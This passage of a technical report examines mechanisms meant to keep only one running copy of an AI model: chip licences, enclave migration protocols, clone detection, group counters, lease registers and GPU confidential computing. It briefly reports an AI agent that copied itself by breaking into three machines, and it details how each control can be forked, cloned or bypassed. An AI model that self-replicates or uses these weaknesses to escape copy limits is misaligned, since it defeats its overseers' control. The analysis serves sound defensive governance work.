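Some sites, including military systems and industrial plants, have no permanent internet connection. Gomes replies that chips can check licences locally, and that operators can renew them when a connection is available or by physical delivery. When a licence expires, the chip can slow down or stop, and inspectors can visit. Petrie likewise suggests licences that last for days, with storage devices carried in by hand if necessary. He notes that the random numbers amount to about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which may worry the operators of an isolated data centre.

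This answer works for licensing chips, but it is less convincing for counting instances. Between renewals, the operators of an offline site and people elsewhere cannot check what the other is running. If the site's licence covers the chips and not particular weights, its operators could start extra copies and shut them down before an inspection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts some loss of real-time enforcement in exchange for national independence, but under a single-instance rule, that loss means that for a period nobody can confirm that there is only one instance.

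Gomes also worries that governments could use the same controls to monitor research or cut off political opponents. He would require several countries to agree before anyone disables a chip, keep public logs of such decisions, and make the rules lapse unless governments renew them. These protections would slow an emergency response to a model that is copying itself, unless licences expire by default.

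Gomes considers adoption by chip makers the main obstacle, rather than technical feasibility. Ansari's ratings suggest that both are obstacles, since chip makers can't adopt a design that nobody has made work. On adoption, Gomes argues that companies would prefer one international standard to many national ones, and that governments could reward safer chips with looser export controls. He cites an August 2025 arrangement that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. This shows that companies will accept conditions in return for a market, although sharing revenue is much simpler than redesigning a chip.

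The chip industry's response to the US Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling, gives a first indication of how it might react to a single-instance rule. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

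Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act in mid-November as part of the annual defence bill, Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The Act is mainly about where chips are. Foster had gone further in 2025, when he told Reuters that he planned a bill to keep chips from starting up without a proper licence. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the Act that avoids mandatory kill switches and leaves the question of slowing chips to a later study.

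## Moving a secure enclave between machines without leaving a copy

Gomes doesn't specify how a move would disable the original model. Researchers have worked out fairly detailed ways to do this for secure enclaves, although the programs they moved were tiny compared with an AI model.

This research addressed a problem for cloud companies, which run customers' software in virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical one. The companies move a virtual machine when they need to repair a server or spread the load. SGX ties an enclave's sealed files and monotonic counters to one processor, so an enclave inside the virtual machine can't open its own files after an ordinary move.

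In 2016, Park and colleagues proposed a new processor instruction for moving an enclave's memory. A year later, Gu and colleagues moved the memory using software alone. Neither group moved the sealed files or the counters. In *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*, Alder and colleagues explain why leaving the counters behind is dangerous and describe a system that moves them too.

### Two wallets from one move

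Suppose the wallet program from the earlier example holds ten coins on machine A. Its sealed file carries the number 1, and A's counter stands at 1. The operator moves the wallet to machine B, where it starts a new counter and spends all ten coins. Machine A still has the old file, and its counter still stands at 1. If the operator restarts the wallet on A, it accepts the file and again holds ten coins, even though the wallet on B has already spent them.

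Alder and colleagues call this a fork, meaning two copies of one enclave whose records have diverged. They argue that a fork would break Teechan, a payment system that was secure as long as its enclaves stayed on the same machines.

Gu's system sets a flag that stops the old enclave from working. If the flag is only in memory, a restart clears it. If it is on disk, the enclave can never return to the original machine, because the system can't tell a legitimate return from a fork.

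A missing counter also causes a problem on the new machine, B. Its counter starts from zero, so it soon reaches numbers already used for the wallet's old files. If the files use a key that works on both machines, an old file numbered 1 passes the check when B's counter reaches 1.

Alder and colleagues therefore set four requirements for a safe move:

- The enclave keeps all the protection it would have if it could not move.
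- The machine's owner has to authorise the move, and the enclave has to arrive at the correct machine.
- Moving does not create any new way to fork the enclave.
- Moving does not create any new way to roll it back.

The requirement about forks is weaker than a rule that only one instance can exist. If someone could already duplicate an enclave on one machine, for example by starting it twice, the move doesn't have to prevent that.

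The authorisation requirement is stricter than a single-instance rule, which would let a model move anywhere as long as the original stopped working. In Palisade's chain of copies, the agent broke into three machines, none of which would have been an authorised destination.

### Delete the counters, then send the key

In this system, each enclave that can move contains a Migration Library, and each physical machine runs a separate Migration Enclave that handles all enclave moves to and from that machine. The cloud company gives the Migration Enclaves their credentials when it sets up the machines.

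A move goes as follows:

1. The part of the application outside the enclave requests the move and names a destination.
2. The library freezes the enclave, so that it stops working.
3. The library deletes the enclave's counters and waits until the platform confirms that they are gone.
4. The library passes the enclave's key and counter values to the local Migration Enclave over an encrypted channel.
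5. The Migration Enclave uses attestation to check that the destination runs a genuine Migration Enclave. The two also check that they belong to the same cloud company.
6. The key and counter values cross to the destination over a secure channel. The Migration Enclave there passes them only to an enclave running exactly the same program as the original.
7. The new enclave confirms that it has them, and the old machine's Migration Enclave erases its data.

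The counters must be deleted before anything leaves the machine. Otherwise, someone could restart the old enclave while the new one was starting up. A deleted SGX counter can never be recreated with the same identifier, so an old file that refers to it causes an error.

The new machine needs counters with the same values. Raising a new counter one step at a time would be slow, because SGX limits how often an enclave can use its counters. The library instead stores an offset and adds it to whatever the hardware counter shows. Here is an invented example in which an enclave moves from machine A to machine B and back:

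| Moment | Offset | Hardware counter | Number the enclave uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A, after seven saves | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| On B, just after the move | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| On B, after three more saves | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Back on A, with a new counter | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The file numbered 7 opens on B, because the sum there is also 7. Back on A, the enclave rejects the same file, because the number has reached 10. Giving the library its old record from A, with an offset of 0, would not work either. That record refers to the deleted counter, so the check fails whatever the offset is.

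### What has to stay secret is small

Only a 128-bit key, up to 256 counter values and a list of the counters in use have to move under protection, a little over a kilobyte in total. The sealed files can travel over any channel because they are encrypted, and copies of them are useless without the key. If the files held a model's weights, they might take up hundreds of gigabytes, but the key would still be 128 bits.

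The old machine's disk may also still hold older records containing the key, sealed so that only the enclave on that machine can open them. The latest record marks the enclave as moved, but the operator can supply an earlier one. Alder and colleagues acknowledge that the library might not detect this, and rely on the missing counter to cause an error. The protection therefore works only if the enclave reads a counter before it uses its saved data. A wallet would do this anyway, because its balance keeps changing. Weights stay the same while a model runs, so a program that loads them has no such reason to use a counter, and its designers would have to add the check.

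Across 1,000 moves, the system added an average of 0.47 seconds to the time needed to move the virtual machine. Not counting Intel's libraries, the two components come to 1,157 lines of code, which is short enough for someone to check by hand.

But the design depends on hardware counters, which SGX no longer offers in the cloud. Alder and colleagues mention ROTE, a system in which enclaves on different machines maintain the counters as a group. The counters would then stay with the group when an enclave moved, but the enclave would still need to bring the keys that identify it to the group.

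### TALOS checks the program after the move

Gomes bases his proposal partly on TALOS, a system presented in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025). TALOS was built for SGX and adapted to a second kind of enclave. Like Alder's system, it moves what an enclave has saved, but it also moves a running program's working memory so that the program can continue where it stopped.

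The destination machine requests the program. The source machine checks the request, suspends the program and sends its encrypted state. The destination loads this state into a new enclave, then records how the code is laid out in memory and which requests the program makes to the operating system as it resumes. It sends back a short fingerprint of these observations. The source compares this with the expected fingerprint and shuts down the original only if the two match.

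Ordinary attestation shows which program an enclave loaded. TALOS adds a check meant to show that the program also resumed correctly, with nothing altered during the move. Without this check, the person moving the program would risk deleting a working original and keeping a broken replacement.

To prevent duplicates, each machine keeps a registry that maps each program's identity to one running instance. Vasileaidis and colleagues write that this leaves a single active copy across the whole infrastructure. But each machine updates its own registry, so the result depends on every machine following the protocol. The identity is a fingerprint of the program's code, so two different programs running the same weights would count as separate instances, and both would be allowed to run.

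TALOS needs a trusted third party before the first move, although the paper states that migration "does not rely on a trusted third party". A trusted orchestrator checks every machine, signs its certificate and supplies the pattern of system requests that a genuine program should make. It can also set the single-instance policy. After that, machines can move programs without contacting the orchestrator, so the system keeps working when the orchestrator is offline. But anyone who controlled the orchestrator could certify an untrustworthy machine. A rule for AI models would also need someone to fill this role.

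Vasileaidis and colleagues report that a complete move takes about 550 milliseconds, although the average times they list for its three stages add up to 807 milliseconds. They mention AI agents as one reason programs will need to move around networks, but they did not test TALOS on an AI model.

### Keyfort allows only one active side

Keyfort, the other system Gomes cites, comes from work on cars. A car's electronics may hold a road toll balance or a paid subscription, and a garage that replaces a part has to transfer these without duplicating them. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, which they designed for enclaves on RISC-V processors. These processors follow an open standard that any chip maker can use.

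Keyfort differs from Alder's system mainly by putting the rules for moving an enclave in the security monitor, a small layer of trusted software that RISC-V enclaves depend on. The monitor runs below the operating system and starts and stops enclaves, so it can enforce the rules even if the operating system is hostile.

A move under Keyfort must either succeed, leaving only the new enclave active, or fail, leaving only the old one active. Computer scientists call this property atomicity. Wilde and colleagues compare six earlier systems and credit only one with it. Alder's system is among the other five.

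The monitor on the destination machine first creates the new enclave in a disabled state. The old enclave encrypts its data and stops accepting input. The old machine's monitor pauses it, and the destination's monitor then lets the new enclave run just far enough to decrypt the data. Once the new enclave reports success, the old machine's monitor destroys the original and sends an acknowledgement. The new enclave starts accepting input only after that acknowledgement. Each attempt uses a fresh key, so data left over from a failed move can't be used later.

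Keyfort adds about 750 lines of trusted code, 540 of them for moves and software updates. Wilde and colleagues tested it on two single-board computers. With up to 16 kilobytes of data, the program was unavailable for less than 0.7 seconds. With one megabyte, it was unavailable for 3.7 seconds, mostly because the boards had more data to encrypt, send and decrypt. Wilde and colleagues recommend keeping the data below 4 kilobytes for services that can't tolerate delays.

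The design also has a version of the counted-instance rule. Each program has a maximum number of instances, one by default, and the monitor won't start more. But each monitor counts only the enclaves on its own device. When a program has several instances, independent ones have to complete the move together. If the instances share data, all but one must shut down before the move.

### When a move fails halfway

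Suppose the source machine sends all of the enclave's data but never receives a confirmation. Either the data or the confirmation was lost, and the source can't determine which. If it restarts the original enclave, there may be two copies, and if it doesn't, there may be none. Extra messages don't remove the problem, because the last message can always go missing.

The systems handle this differently:

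| System | When the original loses the ability to run | If contact breaks at the worst moment |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and colleagues | Before any data leave the machine | The original can't resume, and the data wait on the source machine |
| TALOS | After the source has checked the new copy | The new copy is active and the original is suspended, so resuming it would create a duplicate |
| Keyfort | Before the new copy accepts input | Neither copy works, and the source raises an alarm |

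In Alder's system, the data stay in the source machine's Migration Enclave until someone fixes the problem or chooses another destination. Choosing another destination is safe if the first delivery failed, but if it succeeded and the confirmation was lost, two machines would receive the same key and counter values. Waiting is also risky, because an enclave loses the contents of its memory when the power is cut. The only working copy could be lost unless the Migration Enclave has saved the data.

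Keyfort can undo a failed move until the monitor destroys the original. If the acknowledgement is then lost, neither enclave works. The source can resend it a limited number of times before alerting whoever started the move. Wilde and colleagues chose to risk having no working copy. They had considered keeping the original until the destination confirmed that it was running, which would have let the system recover without human help, but both enclaves might have been active for a while.

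If the monitor crashes and restarts in the middle of a move, it needs a record of how far the move got, so it keeps that record in memory that nobody can roll back. On a device without such memory, an attacker could supply an outdated record and leave both enclaves running or neither.

A short overlap is more serious for a wallet than for a model. Two wallets can spend the same coins within seconds, but two instances of a model in approved enclaves, on machines the developer knows about, do little harm if one of them soon stops. Keeping the original until the new copy is confirmed therefore suits an honest operator with an unreliable connection. However, the overlap is short only if the missing message eventually arrives, and an operator who wanted two copies could interfere with the network to stop it arriving, so Keyfort's order is safer against a dishonest operator.

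Someone could also cause a loss deliberately. Alder and colleagues leave sabotage out of their analysis, reasoning that someone who controls a machine can always switch it off. That is reasonable when the owner has a backup, but a strict single-instance rule forbids one, so breaking the connection at the wrong moment could destroy a model that was expensive to train. A developer would probably insist on keeping a spare key somewhere, and whoever held it could create a second copy.

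### Intel's version for whole virtual machines

The methods so far are research prototypes. Intel (2025) has published a specification for moving entire protected virtual machines, which use Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a newer technology than SGX. It requires that either the source or the destination may run after a move, but never both, even if an error interrupts the process.

Two tokens prevent the original virtual machine and its new copy from both running. The source machine copies most of the memory while the virtual machine is still running, and resends any part that changes. It then pauses the virtual machine, sends the remaining data and issues a start token, which certifies that the original will not run. The destination needs this token to start the new copy. The source can cancel the move on its own until it issues the start token. After that, the original can resume only if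 the destination returns an abort token, which certifies that the new copy will not run. If the destination broke down permanently before starting the new copy or returning an abort token, the original would presumably stay paused.

Both machines have to be switched on during the move. Intel does not support saving a protected virtual machine as a file and starting it later. Doing so would raise further security problems that the specification does not address. Operators often use such files as backups, but they are a risk for a single-instance rule because someone can start an ordinary saved file any number of times.

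Adding the ability to move also gave attackers a new target. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review that Google carried out with Intel in 2025. One flaw found in the review could expose a virtual machine's entire decrypted contents to the company hosting it during a move. A malicious host could then build another virtual machine from those contents, SecurityWeek reported. In February 2026, Intel released firmware updates and an advisory covering this and other flaws, whose overall severity it rated as high (Intel, 2026).

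For a model, such a flaw would defeat the rule, because the host could read the weights. The start and abort tokens would not prevent this even if they worked perfectly, since they control only which virtual machine runs.

### How far this is from a frontier model

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up 119 gigabytes, more than seven million times the 16 kilobytes that Keyfort moved in about 1.5 seconds. At Keyfort's rate for larger amounts of data, about three seconds per megabyte, moving the weights would take about four days.

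That comparison exaggerates the problem because AI servers are much faster than Keyfort's test boards. The weights also don't have to follow the same route as the key. As in Alder's system, the encrypted files could already be at the destination when the key arrives.

The new machine would still have to load the weights into its AI chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured this loading time on Nvidia's B300, a recent chip, in its protected mode. Loading GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took 287 seconds with the default software, although the hardware could have moved the same data in well under a minute. If the original had to stop before loading began, users would be without the model for nearly five minutes. Loading the weights before stopping the original would avoid most of the wait, but two machines would then hold usable weights. Only a restriction like Keyfort's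 disabled state would prevent the second from running.

AI chips are another obstacle. Intel's specification requires the host to disconnect any device that has access to a virtual machine's protected memory before pausing the virtual machine. That would include a protected AI chip with such access, so the contents of the chip's own memory would stay behind. A reply in *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that Nvidia's chips don't currently support live migration in protected mode. The reply calls the task "delicate" because a malicious operator could move a customer's data to a machine of the operator's choosing. In the enclave systems, authorisation and attestation are meant to prevent this.

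A frontier model runs on many chips, each holding part of the weights. Either every part must move or none, because a partial move would leave neither side with a complete model. As an invented example, if a model is split across 64 chips and each part has a 1% chance of failing to transfer, at least one part would fail in about 47% of moves, though a real system would retry. Keyfort can coordinate several instances of a small program, but its test boards could run no more than three enclaves each.

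As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that moves a large model between protected machines, whether the model runs on one chip or many. Published measurements cover small enclaves or the speed of AI chips without migration. Even for ordinary software, moving protected virtual machines is not a standard service. Google Cloud lists its Intel TDX machines among those that do not support live migration, and gives customers seven days' notice before stopping these machines for maintenance.

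Customers then have to restart their software. A restart can put a model on a different machine, but it doesn't disable the original. Anyone who still has the encrypted weights can start another copy wherever they can get the key.

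## Why secure enclaves cannot tell how many copies are running

Someone may be able to make a second copy of a program in an enclave without moving it. In the earlier wallet example, the owner started the program twice on one machine, and attestation accepted both copies. Briongos and colleagues looked for the same weakness in published software for Intel's SGX.

Attestation gives a hardware-signed statement of an enclave's identity. In SGX, this statement includes one identifier for the enclave's program and another for its developer. Two enclaves running the same program on the same machine have the same identifiers, and Intel acknowledges that nothing distinguishes them. The statement therefore can't prove that only one copy is running, which a single-instance rule requires.

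SGX does block some ways of making a copy:

| Way to get a second copy | Does SGX block it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the memory of a running enclave | Yes | The processor ties each encrypted page of memory to one enclave |
| Open the enclave's sealed files on another machine | Yes | The sealing key depends on the machine |
| Start the same program again on the same machine | No | Only the machine's resources limit the number |

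Suppose a developer checks an enclave's attestation and sends it the key to a model's weights. The enclave seals the key so that it can recover it after a restart. Every other enclave running the same program on that machine can now open the sealed key, so five instances may run when the developer approved only one. The number of copies is limited because they must all run on that machine, and each needs enough memory for the model.

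If the enclave doesn't save the key, every new copy has to get it from the developer. But a key request from a second copy looks exactly like one from the first copy after a restart.

### Fourteen of 72 applications

Briongos and colleagues took their sample from two public lists of SGX projects. They left out projects without proper documentation. They also left out libraries and frameworks, because only a complete program can be cloned. They read the design papers and any available source code for the remaining 72 applications.

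They found 14 applications, about 20%, that were open to cloning:

- Five were databases that keep essential records only in memory. A dishonest host can connect two customers to different copies, so that neither sees the other's changes.
- Seven were programs that save their records, mostly databases. Two copies can produce two valid versions, and the host can choose which one to load.
- Two were privacy services that mix many users' requests to hide who asked for what. If each user gets a separate copy, there is nothing to mix.

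Eleven of the 14 had no protection against forks. The other three used monotonic counters, which stopped rollbacks but not clones.

One of the three was BI-SGX, which lets researchers run computations on other people's private data. Earlier work had found a rollback flaw in it and proposed fixing it with a counter. Briongos and colleagues built the fixed version, ran two copies at once and got two different records with the same counter number. The host could then choose which record a researcher's query would use.

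Only one application, Proof of Luck, prevented cloning without outside help. It reserves every counter on the machine when it starts, leaving none for a second copy or any other program.

### What "not applicable" means for a model

The table marks cloning as "not applicable" to all seven machine-learning applications in the sample because the study counts an application as vulnerable only if an attacker can exploit the enclave's state in a meaningful way. A model's weights stay the same while it answers questions, so a customer loses nothing if two identical copies share the work. The label therefore doesn't mean that a model in an enclave can't be duplicated, and under a single-instance rule the second copy is itself the violation, even if no customer is harmed.

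Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, distinguish rollback from cloning more clearly. They call an enclave stateless if it saves nothing between runs, or only something that never changes, such as a signing key. An attacker can't roll back a stateless enclave, because there is no older state to restore, but can still clone it. If the program's output is partly random, the attacker can benefit by running many clones and keeping the most favourable result. This could also work on language models, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

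One of the seven applications, DP-GBDT, does have changing state. It trains a model on private data under a privacy budget, a limit on how much the results may reveal about the people in the data. *MammothDP* (2026) describes how an attacker could reuse the budget by restoring an older file in which it is still unused. DP-GBDT uses a counter to prevent this. Two copies that start with the same unused budget would seem to cause a similar problem, but the table marks cloning as not applicable here too, without explanation. An AI agent with a spending limit would also have changing state to protect.

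### Counting copies on one machine

An enclave can't solve the problem alone because, after a crash, it relies on the disk of the host, which is the suspected attacker. According to *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), no protocol can recover smoothly from crashes and also prevent rollbacks without extra hardware. The paper's system only detects attacks, by having the enclave's clients keep track of what they have seen. Preventing a second copy requires a record outside the enclave, kept by something that has to be trusted.

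SGX's own counters were poorly suited to keeping that record even when they were available. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found that incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that incremented its counter every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in about three days. Removing the motherboard's battery also deleted all the counters.

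On RISC-V processors, the trusted firmware can count the running copies, as in Keyfort, the system for cars described earlier. Wilde and colleagues also add the permitted number of copies to the attestation report, so a developer could check that a device allows only one copy before sending it a key. SGX's attestation does not allow this check. The developer still has to trust the firmware, and the limit applies to each device separately, so ten devices could run one copy each.

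*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for SGX enclaves to detect running copies of themselves without an outside party. The program, CloneBuster, uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the processor share. Each enclave fills an agreed part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long the data take to read. A second copy uses the same part and pushes the data out, which makes reading slower. CloneBuster then applies a simple rule to determine whether the pattern of slow reads indicates a copy.

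CloneBuster reached an F1 score of up to 0.99 even with a demanding program in the background. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most clones and raises few false alarms. With a video encoder in the background and a long observation period, CloneBuster missed 0.2% of clones and raised a false alarm in 1% of the periods without a clone. It slowed the tested programs by 4% to 5% on average.

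Those error rates are a bigger problem for a model that must be unique all the time. One observation period lasts about an eighth of a millisecond on the test processor, so with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each period, nonstop checking would produce around 80 false alarms a second. CloneBuster is meant to run during short critical steps, such as between reading a counter and raising it.

CloneBuster also has a version that allows a fixed number of copies and raises an alarm when there are more. In tests with limits of two to five copies, its F1 score stayed above 0.91.

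CloneBuster detects only copies of the same program on the same machine, so two different programs holding the same weights would not detect each other. It also assumes that the cloud company describes its processors honestly. It is designed for an attacker who has taken over the operating system, which is closer to the case of a misaligned model than to that of a dishonest owner. Such an attacker can still set off false alarms by deliberately disturbing the cache, which would shut down the legitimate copy if the enclave stops at every alarm.

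### Machines that vouch for one another

ROTE stores an enclave's counter on a group of machines. When the enclave saves new data, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on the other machines. After a restart, it gets the latest value from them and rejects any file with an older value. On a local network, this adds only one or two milliseconds.

The group has to be large enough to work when some machines are unreachable or compromised. Matetic and colleagues give the size as n = f + 2u + 1, where f is the number of compromised machines and u the number of unreachable ones. Tolerating one compromised machine and two unreachable ones takes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 machines. Each save or check needs answers from four of them, which is possible even if two are unreachable. Any two sets of four machines out of six share at least two machines. Since at most one of those is compromised, at least one honest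 machine that saw the last save also takes part in the next check.

Matetic and colleagues conclude that an attacker can break this protection only by resetting every machine in the group to its initial state. That is hard for an intruder, but a cloud company that owns all the machines might manage it.

Niu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Narrator*, report a flaw in how ROTE's machines rejoin the group after a restart, which lets an attacker roll back or fork the programs that rely on ROTE. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, present what they call the first correct recovery method of this kind that needs neither special hardware nor persistent storage. It works even if every machine is rolled back at some point, provided this doesn't happen too often.

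The group also has to be unique. If an attacker can set up two groups, each can approve its own copy of a program. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to create the group and admit only one enclave per machine. Narrator replaces the administrator with a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Each enclave derives an identifier from its machine and program, then checks the blockchain for it. The enclave stops if the identifier is already there, because another enclave on that machine has registered.

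After setup, Narrator's group no longer needs the blockchain. With five machines on a local network, it handled about 6,000 updates a second. But an enclave that crashes halfway through registration can never join, because the crash looks the same as an attempt to create a second group. The systems for moving enclaves had a similar problem with lost messages.

Groups like ROTE's are also inflexible. *ReplicaTEE* (2018) notes that the membership is fixed, that a protected program must run on one of the group's machines, and that ROTE does not handle programs spread over several enclaves. A large model may well need several. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) says that being able to change members is critical for real services, and that a later system, Nimble, allows it. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system handled several thousand requests a second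 with a delay of 30 milliseconds in one setup.

### A blockchain as the register

A program could also record every change on a blockchain. Niu and colleagues report that each entry on Bitcoin takes up to an hour and incurs an average fee of $1.60, which is far too slow and expensive for a busy payment system. A register of AI models would need an entry only when a copy starts, moves or stops, so the delay would matter less.

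It is harder to make sure that enclaves read the blockchain correctly. An enclave can reach the blockchain only through the host's network connection, and a dishonest host can hold back recent entries. Some programs also answer customers without checking the blockchain.

Wilde and colleagues studied 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains and found new cloning flaws in three platforms ready for public use: Ten, Phala and the Secret Network. On Phala, a host could run two copies of a program under one address and choose which one answered a customer, and the customer couldn't tell. Phala had the orderly public record that is supposed to prevent forks, but the record didn't include which copy had answered.

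For stateless enclaves, Wilde and colleagues recommend temporary identities. Each enclave creates a new identity when it starts and loses it when it stops, so two copies can be told apart. A register can then list one of them as valid, but a legitimate copy has to register again after every restart.

### A register that issues leases

*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) describes a central register for "single-instance" services, which comes closest to what a rule for AI models would need. The paper starts with a simple version that approves a new copy only if no other copy is running. This fails when the running copy stops responding, because it may have crashed or the host may be blocking its messages. As in an interrupted move, there could be two copies running if the register approves a new one, or none if it refuses.

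The proposed solution is a lease, which is permission to run for a limited time, typically a few seconds. Software inside the enclave checks the lease about once a second and before the program sends anything out. A copy that has lost its lease to another copy shuts down. Two copies may briefly exist at once, but the one without a lease can't send out its results.

The register has to wait briefly after a lease ends before issuing a new one, because clocks differ and the old copy may not have checked its lease yet. If the lease ends at time L, the register can issue a new one at L + 2ε + P, where ε is the largest clock error and P is the time between checks. For example, if a lease ends ten seconds after noon, clocks are accurate to 0.1 seconds, and copies check every second, the next copy can start 11.2 seconds after noon.

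This calculation depends on a clock that the host can't manipulate. If a host could slow the clock inside an enclave, an expired lease would still look valid. Fernandez and colleagues assume a trustworthy clock and leave its design for later work.

The remedies compare as follows. All of them also depend on the processor's own protection.

| Remedy | What else has to be trusted | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
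| SGX hardware counters | The memory that holds them | Miss clones, and no longer available in the cloud |
| Keyfort | The device's firmware | Counts copies on one device only |
| CloneBuster | The cloud company's description of its processors | Works on one machine only and raises false alarms |
| ROTE | An administrator at setup, then enough of the group's machines | Fixed membership |
| Narrator | A blockchain at setup, then enough of the group's machines | A crash during setup excludes an enclave for good |
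| Blockchain for every change | Enough of the blockchain's participants | Delays and fees |
| Lease register | The register and an accurate clock | Programs stop if they can't renew |

### When the register is down or compromised

A protected program must keep renewing its lease to run. If it can't reach the register, it pauses when the lease expires, even if nothing is wrong with the program or its machine. Fernandez and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the lease records on several machines, more than half of which must be working. They used three in their tests, so if two fail, no program can renew its lease. A single register may serve thousands of enclaves, so such a failure could pause the programs in all of them.

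If a register worked 99.9% of the time, for example, it would be down for almost nine hours a year. Every model that depends on leases of a few seconds would be down for about that long too, on top of its own failures.

Longer leases reduce the dependence on the register but make other problems worse. With a one-day lease, a model could keep running through an outage of several hours. But if its machine was destroyed just after a renewal, nobody could safely start a replacement for almost a day. A developer who wanted to stop a misbehaving copy by refusing to renew its lease would have to wait just as long. The offline sites in Gomes's proposal require the same trade-off.

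An attacker who controls the register can approve extra copies or shut down every copy. Restoring old lease records could also allow an extra copy, since they may show a lease as free when a copy is using it. Fernandez and colleagues therefore encrypt the records, protect them with counters in separate devices, and allow only a fixed list of machines to store them.

The researchers also had to prevent someone from cloning the register's own database. Each copy of the database must write its identity to the counter device and keep checking the device, and it shuts down if it finds a different identity there. With these checks, the counter does prove uniqueness. The researchers tested a simplified model of this procedure with software that searches every possible sequence of events, and found none in which two copies were in charge at once.

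These defences target intruders and dishonest hosts. They don't restrain whoever is authorised to set the register's rules, who could approve a second copy or refuse to approve any. The register also can't detect a fake enclave that uses a stolen attestation key, so it could issue a valid lease to an ordinary program whose owner can read and copy the weights.

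## Secure enclaves on AI chips, and how well they hold up

The enclaves described so far run on a computer's main processor, the CPU, but large models run on GPUs. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that keeping a whole model inside a CPU enclave can make it up to 50 times slower.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this by hiding only the most sensitive weights in the enclave and leaving the rest on an ordinary GPU. Li and colleagues tested such methods against a thief who could also download similar public models. By their measure, the thief did 3.85 to 4.56 times as well against these methods as against a fully hidden model. With nothing hidden, the figure was 4.57, so the methods gave little protection. Li and colleagues instead propose starting from a public model and hiding small private additions to it, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to keep the whole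 model secret.

Nvidia instead extended the enclave from the CPU to the GPU, starting with its Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100. The industry calls this confidential computing. The newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations also support it.

### From encrypted file to working model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could run a model on a cloud company's machines without letting the company read the weights. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, since renamed Irregular. On Nvidia's chips, the weights get from storage to the GPU roughly as follows:

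1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The cloud company starts a protected virtual machine on the CPU and puts the GPU into its protected mode.
3. The CPU and GPU each produce a signed attestation report. The GPU's signature depends on a secret that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory.
4. A verifier compares the reports with reference values, and checks that Nvidia has not revoked the GPU's certificates.
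5. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation document. The key service checks the document, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. Only the enclave can open it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in memory that both can reach.
7. The GPU decrypts the weights into a protected region of its own memory.

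After that, the weights are unencrypted. A GPU can compute only on readable data, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's system. At this stage, a hardware barrier protects the weights by blocking outside access to the memory that holds them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too slow for large models.

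Whoever controls the key service can read the weights. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account there could change the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking any enclave. A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but must then build it securely and implement the attestation checks correctly.

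Another option is to put the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. RAND's five-level scale for the security of model weights effectively requires this at its top two levels, which are meant to withstand attackers as capable as national governments. Keeping the key in the enclave would make moving a model harder, though, because the new machine needs the key. Some enclaves also have no permanent storage of their own, so a power cut could destroy the key.

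Every new copy needs the key, so the key service is a natural place to count copies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key but don't propose a limit. Even with a limit, the service would have trouble distinguishing a restarted enclave from a second one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that a model trained outside an enclave is unencrypted before step 1. Under a single-instance rule, the developer would have to destroy that version because it would count as an extra usable copy.

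### What stays unencrypted

A large model usually needs several GPUs, which exchange data over a fast connection that Nvidia calls NVLink. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes which connections each GPU generation encrypts. The last row comes from Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* and from VentureBeat.

| System | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU |
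|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU | Encrypted | Not used |
| Eight Hopper GPUs | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
| Up to eight Blackwell GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (72 GPUs and 36 CPUs) | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted in the eight-GPU Hopper mode to improve performance. Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic. During inference, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, so someone intercepting the traffic would not see the weights directly.

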